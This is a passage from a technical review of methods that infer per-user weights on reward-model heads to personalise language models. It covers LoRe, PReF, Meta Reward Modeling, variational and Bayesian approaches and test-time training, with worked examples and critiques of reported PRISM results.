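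The size of the loss is also unclear. In that run, the reported accuracy was 7.1 points lower than a single reward model's on academic prompts and 4.4 points lower on professional ones, with little change in the other two categories. Weighted by the number of pairs, these differences would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points, but the reported overall drop is 0.9. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the breakdown by category is weak evidence that routing caused the loss.

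## Weights inferred for one person: learned bases and Bayesian estimates

The router in the previous section adapts to attributes such as humour, for which a dataset can supply 50 labelled examples. A person may answer only ten questions, and may want a combination of attributes that no dataset labels. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore learn a small set of reward functions from many users' choices, then estimate only the weights for each new user.

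The idea comes from recommender systems. In a table with one row per user and one column per answer, each cell is for the reward that user would give that answer, and nearly all the cells are empty. If tastes vary in only a few ways, each row is a weighted sum of a few shared rows, so a handful of a user's choices is enough to fill in the rest of their row. The shared rows are the heads, together called a basis, and the weights are the user's profile.

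### LoRe: heads and users fitted together

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, put K linear heads on a frozen reward model with 4,096 features. They fit the heads and every user's weights at the same time, minimising

average over users of (average over the user's pairs of −ln σ(Σ a_k m_k))

where m_k is head k's margin. Averaging within each user first stops people with many labels from dominating. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. For a new user, LoRe keeps the heads fixed and minimises the same loss over the weights alone.

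The table shows accuracy for users outside the training data.

| Dataset | Examples per new user | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, near uniform | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TLDR | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM's simulated users are random weightings of ten existing reward models, so a weighted sum of heads is the correct model by construction. In the "very diverse" version, almost every user follows just one of the ten. The other two datasets contain real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and between chatbot answers (PRISM). Accuracy for new users rose steadily on all three datasets as Bose and colleagues added examples.

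With so few examples, the fitting step produces concentrated profiles. Suppose a user has labelled one pair, on which three heads have margins of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The loss falls as the weighted average of these margins rises. The highest possible average is 0.9, so the best fit gives the first head all the weight. For any n comparisons, some best-fitting profile uses at most n heads. A PRISM user with four examples can therefore end up with weight on four heads or fewer, however many things that person cares about.

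### PReF: choosing what to ask

PReF, the system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows weights of either sign and any size. It starts from a table of which users preferred which answer in each pair. It applies singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to get initial values for the heads and the weights, then refines both by minimising the log loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. Without the decomposition or the penalty, results varied much more between training runs.

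A new user's weights come from logistic regression with the same kind of penalty. For the single comparison above, the weights are proportional to the margins. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, an effective number of 2.7 heads. LoRe's rule gives an effective number of 1 for the same user and answer.

PReF also chooses its questions. It keeps a matrix of how much it has learned about each combination of heads:

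H = Σ P(1 − P) m mᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions asked so far, m lists the heads' margins on a question, P is the predicted probability of the user's choice, and β is the penalty strength. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to √(mᵀ H⁻¹ m).

Suppose there are two heads, β is 0.1, and the user has answered three questions, each with a pair of answers whose scores differed by 1 on the first head and not at all on the second. If P was about 50% each time, H is 0.85 for the first head and 0.1 for the second. Another question like these has an uncertainty of 1.1, while a question whose answers differ by 1 on only the second head has an uncertainty of 3.2. PReF would therefore ask about the second head, generating a pair of answers that differ on it. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

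Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with two other personalisation methods on simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for short answers.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL, which encodes the user's choices as a vector | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL, which scores answers by distance from an ideal point | 56% | 59% | 61% |

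The paper's text describes these figures as AUC-ROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, but the caption calls them win rates against unpersonalised responses. Either way, PReF kept improving after ten answers and VPL did not.

They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is some of the best evidence from real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. If most volunteers shared a taste that GPT-4o's default answers don't suit, one profile for everyone might have worked as well. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to another volunteer would have tested this.

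### Meta Reward Modeling: a learned starting point

LoRe and PReF estimate each new user's weights from scratch. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns starting weights that work well after very brief adaptation to a user. For each training user, its method, Meta Reward Modeling, adjusts the weights on a tenth of the user's preference pairs and then measures the loss on the rest. It updates the starting weights and the heads to reduce that loss. Users with high losses count for more in training, to protect people with unusual tastes.

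One gradient step on a comparison changes the weights by

new a_k = starting a_k + α (1 − P) m_k

where α is the step size. With starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4, margins of −1 and +2, and a step size of 0.5, the model first gives the user's choice a probability of 55%. After the step, the weights are 0.375 and 0.85 and the probability is 79%.

The real steps are much smaller. Cai and colleagues use a step size of 0.001 on PRISM with the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves each weight by about the step size. Unless the starting weights are tiny too, one step leaves all users with nearly the same profile. The profiles would then be similar because of the training settings, even if the users' tastes differed.

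The main experiments also use only two heads, because accuracy improved slightly from one head to two and then levelled off. Fitting each user's weights without the learned starting point lowered accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, slightly below the 64.2% of a single shared reward. With so little data per person, a good starting point seems to matter more than the freedom to fit each user's weights.

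### The same rewards from different weights

Training chooses the heads of a learned basis, and many sets of heads fit the data equally well. Take a user with weights (1, 0) on two heads, and replace the heads with

new head 1 = (head 1 − head 2) / √2
new head 2 = (head 1 + head 2) / √2

This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees. The user's weights become (0.71, 0.71). For an answer that the original heads score 3 and 1:

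| | Scores | Weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| Rotated heads | 1.41, 2.83 | 0.71, 0.71 | 3 |

The rotation changes no rewards or choices, but it raises the first user's effective number of heads from 1 to 2. A second user, with weights of (0.71, 0.71) on the original heads, has weights of (0, 1) on the rotated ones, so their effective number falls from 2 to 1. The concentration of a user's weights therefore reflects the choice of coordinates rather than the user's preferences.

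Shenfeld and colleagues point out that any invertible matrix can transform the heads in this way if its inverse transforms the weights. PReF penalises large weights, but the penalty is the same for every rotation because rotating the weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged (1² + 0² equals 0.71² + 0.71², apart from rounding). The initial decomposition favours particular axes, though later training can move away from them.

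LoRe's rule that weights be non-negative and sum to 1 excludes this rotation, since 0.71 and 0.71 sum to 1.41. It still leaves plenty of freedom. Consider these replacements:

new head 1 = 1.5 × head 1 − 0.5 × head 2
new head 2 = 1.5 × head 2 − 0.5 × head 1

A user with weights (1, 0) now has (0.75, 0.25), and one with (0, 1) has (0.25, 0.75). Both profiles obey the rule and the rewards are unchanged, but the effective number rises from 1 to 1.8. LoRe can represent the new heads because they are also linear, so its training loss is the same for both versions.

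Two kinds of evidence remain valid after a change of basis. Researchers can compare the rewards that users would give to a common set of answers, since those rewards don't depend on the axes. On PersonalLLM, where the true weights are known, researchers could also check whether users who follow one reward model get more concentrated profiles than users who follow several.

Fixing the heads in advance removes the freedom to rotate them. If head 1 is a readability formula, rotating it would change its definition. HelpSteer2's heads have this advantage over LoRe's because ratings of a named attribute determine each one. Naming a learned head afterwards is weaker. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along each of PReF's main axes, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", but rotated axes would have produced different labels.

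### Two users with the same average profile

Even when the heads are fixed, equal weights can describe two different situations. Suppose one user is known to weight two heads equally, while another follows only one of them and it is unknown which. On the next pair, the heads' margins in favour of answer A are +3 and −1.

| | Balances both heads | Follows one, unknown which |
|---|---|---|
| Possible profiles | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally likely |
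| Average profile | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of each weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of choosing A | 73% | 61% |
| Average profile after choosing A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.78, 0.22 |

For the user who balances both, the total margin is 1, which gives a predicted probability of 73%. For the other user, the prediction is the average of 95% and 27%, or 61%. A bar chart of average weights would look the same for both users, even though the first user's preference is known and the second's is uncertain. The system would learn a lot by asking the second user another question, but nothing by asking the first.

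HyRe's weights, read as probabilities that each head is the right one, always describe the second situation. LoRe and PReF each report a single best estimate and treat it as describing the first situation. Telling the two situations apart requires a probability distribution over profiles.

### Variational Reward Factorization: a distribution for each user

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a Gaussian distribution in a 64-dimensional space. A small network reads one comparison at a time and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for it. The system then multiplies these Gaussians, which weights each mean by its precision (one over the variance).

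In one dimension, suppose a first comparison gives a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second gives 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The precisions are 4 and 1, so the combined mean is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4 and the standard deviation is √(1/5) ≈ 0.45. The combined standard deviation would still be 0.45 if the second mean were 1 or 30, because the formula doesn't use the distance between the means.

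This makes one of the paper's case studies hard to interpret. It compares two PRISM users with ten comparisons each. The user whose choices span five preference styles has higher uncertainty than the user whose choices span two. Lee, Kweon and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the first user's preferences. But the network processes each comparison separately, and disagreement between comparisons does not affect the uncertainty of the product, so the extra uncertainty must come from the individual comparisons. The effect of having little data is clearer, since every additional comparison reduces the standard deviation.

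#### From distances to weights

Each head has a Gaussian in the same space. The squared distance between user u and head k is

d_k = (|μ_u − μ_k|² + |σ_u − σ_k|²) / 64

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and a softmax of −d_k divided by a temperature gives the weights. Uncertainty therefore enters through how well the user's standard deviation matches each head's. In a one-dimensional example with a temperature of 1, the user's mean is 0, head A has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and head B has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

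| User's standard deviation | Weight of head A | Weight of head B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

As the uncertainty grows, the weight moves to the head with the wider distribution rather than settling at an even split. If both heads had the same standard deviation, the user's uncertainty would add the same amount to both distances and cancel out. The weights alone are a poor guide to how sure the system is, so a plot should show σ_u next to them.

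#### A loss that treats spread as doubt

During training, the system lowers its confidence when the heads disagree about a pair. With M = Σ a_k m_k as the total margin and V = Σ a_k (m_k − M)² as the weighted variance of the heads' margins, the predicted probability is

P = σ(M / √(1 + πV/8))

For the pair above, M is 1, V is 4 and P is 65%. That is closer to the 61% for a user who follows one unknown head than to the 73% for a user who balances both. In effect, the loss treats a profile spread across heads as uncertainty about which head the user follows, even when the user wants a balance. This treatment can't change which answer wins, because dividing M by a positive number keeps its sign.

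It also makes the choice of heads less arbitrary. LoRe's loss is the same for the profiles (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) in the earlier example, but V is zero for the first and usually positive for the second. Where the model ranks pairs correctly, this difference favors heads on which users' weights are concentrated. A concentrated profile may then partly reflect the loss, as with the sparse mixture-of-experts model.

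The adjustment seems to help, since replacing it with ordinary log loss lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on PRISM averaged 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single shared reward. On one version of TLDR, however, the gap was slightly larger than the shared reward's. Lee, Kweon and colleagues did not try dividing the shared model's margins by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence.

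### Bayesian Pairwise Merging: named rewards with error bars

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer weights on rewards they define in advance. For summaries of radiology reports, they use 29 rewards. Ten measure textual similarity to a reference summary, nine measure clinical content, five measure general summary quality, and five compare the summary's form with the reference's, including how far it compresses the findings.

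They divide each reward by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable. For each comparison, they also divide all the margins by the largest one in absolute value. A pair of nearly identical summaries therefore counts as much as a pair that differs greatly. If d_k is the scaled margin for reward k, the model is

P = σ(Σ a_k d_k / τ)

where the temperature τ describes how consistently the user chooses. Before any feedback, a prior distribution covers all profiles of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Bayes' rule then updates the prior on the user's choices, and a sampling algorithm draws thousands of profiles from the result, the posterior. The average of these draws is the estimate, and their spread shows what remains uncertain.

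The prior's average profile weights all 29 rewards equally, so its effective number of rewards is 29. But the chosen prior favours uneven profiles, and a typical user drawn from it has an effective number of only about 8. The even average reflects uncertainty about which rewards matter most to a particular user.

A posterior mean also changes gradually with evidence. With three rewards, a prior that treats all profiles as equally likely, and the comparison with margins of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each weight stays within about 0.01 of one third, whereas LoRe's rule put all the weight on the first head.

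#### What the plots show

Shen, Wu and colleagues plot prior and posterior distributions for six of the 16 reward weights in a story-writing task, using two simulated personas. After 500 comparisons, the weights for the "Literary" persona have shifted towards expressive writing, and those for the "Librarian" towards clear, coherent stories. The position of each curve shows how much weight the reward has, and its width shows how uncertain that weight is, which a simple bar chart would not show.

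They also summarise the uncertainty in one number, the average standard deviation of the weights after feedback divided by the average before it. Without feedback, this ratio is 1. The number of comparisons doesn't determine the ratio, since questions can be redundant. Ten comparisons can directly inform at most ten of the 28 independent directions in which 29 weights can vary. If two similarity measures always had the same margin, feedback could reveal the sum of their weights but not the individual weights, even though each weight belongs to a named reward.

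In simulations where the model's assumptions held, 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time after both 10 and 25 comparisons. Intervals from the prior alone did about as well. Coverage after 25 comparisons was close to 90% mainly because the intervals had barely narrowed from the prior.

#### Do the weights change behaviour?

Shen, Wu and colleagues train one small add-on to a language model for each reward, then use the user's weights to average the add-ons' parameters rather than to rank finished answers. Language models playing personas supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The table shows how often they preferred the output of Bayesian Pairwise Merging after 100 comparisons, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

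| Task | Rewards | Against equal weights | Against maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 29 | 91.7% | 28.4% |
| Image captions | 21 | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Stories | 16 | 64.3% | 43.4% |

The inferred weights clearly beat equal ones. But the last column compares them with the weights that best fit the same choices without any prior, and the personas preferred those on every task. The inferred weights, which average over possible profiles, varied less between samples of feedback. They probably lost because averaging pulls the weights towards equality, which makes the output less distinctive. A cautious estimate of a user's profile can therefore differ from the profile that is most useful for that user.

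A further test used the weights to train new summarisation models for two personas: a ward doctor who dislikes omissions, and an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion first and in few words. Models trained with each persona's inferred weights beat models trained with equal weights or with the other persona's weights. The second comparison matters more for personalisation because it shows that the profiles capture a difference between the two doctors. Beating equal weights could just mean that some of the 29 rewards are useless to everyone. The evidence still comes from simulated doctors with clear-cut instructions.

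### Individual weights and real people

PRISM allows a comparison on choices by real people, because three of the papers measured accuracy on its new users.

| Experiment | One shared reward | LoRe | Paper's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | LoRe |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% (Meta Reward Modeling) |
| Lee, Kweon and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% (Variational Reward Factorization) |

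When two other groups ran LoRe, its ten-point gain disappeared, and it scored slightly below the shared reward both times. Lee, Kweon and colleagues used a different and much smaller backbone, which might explain their result. Cai and colleagues used features from the same family of reward models as the original LoRe experiments and nearly the same number of users, so their result is harder to explain. The newer methods beat the shared reward by only 0.7 and 1.4 points.

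This agrees with what Eldagla and colleagues found for real users. Gains are much larger on PersonalLLM, where the users are constructed as weighted sums. Because PRISM has only a few noisy labels per person, a profile inferred from them is weak evidence about that person, whatever its shape.

### Test-time training: changing the network instead

All these methods assume that a user's taste lies somewhere among the heads' weighted sums. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, drop this assumption and update part of the network itself from the user's past choices. For each past comparison, they change a weight matrix W in some of the layers by

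W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the layer's activations for the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction derived from the reward head, and η is the step size. The update raises the scores of new answers whose activations resemble those of answers the user chose. It takes one forward pass through the network, without the backward pass that ordinary training needs.

The table shows accuracy with a 0.5B backbone. The first two datasets define users by the qualities they value, such as honesty or helpfulness.

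| Dataset | One shared reward | Meta Reward Modeling | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Test-time training did best on all three, and also on a 1B backbone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a few shared heads are too restrictive for complex tastes, although their comparison includes only one method with user-specific head weights, Meta Reward Modeling. The PersonalLLM scores are far below those in the earlier tests, where even a shared reward exceeded 86%, so the test sets must differ.

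They also swapped the chosen and rejected labels in users' histories. This changed 78% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 14% for models that read the history as part of the prompt. The predictions therefore depend on what the user chose, not just on which topics came up.

A model adapted this way has no head weights to plot, but in a simplified version with one updated layer, the change in an answer's score is a sum with one term for each of the user's past comparisons. A researcher could plot those terms to see which comparisons raised or lowered the score.
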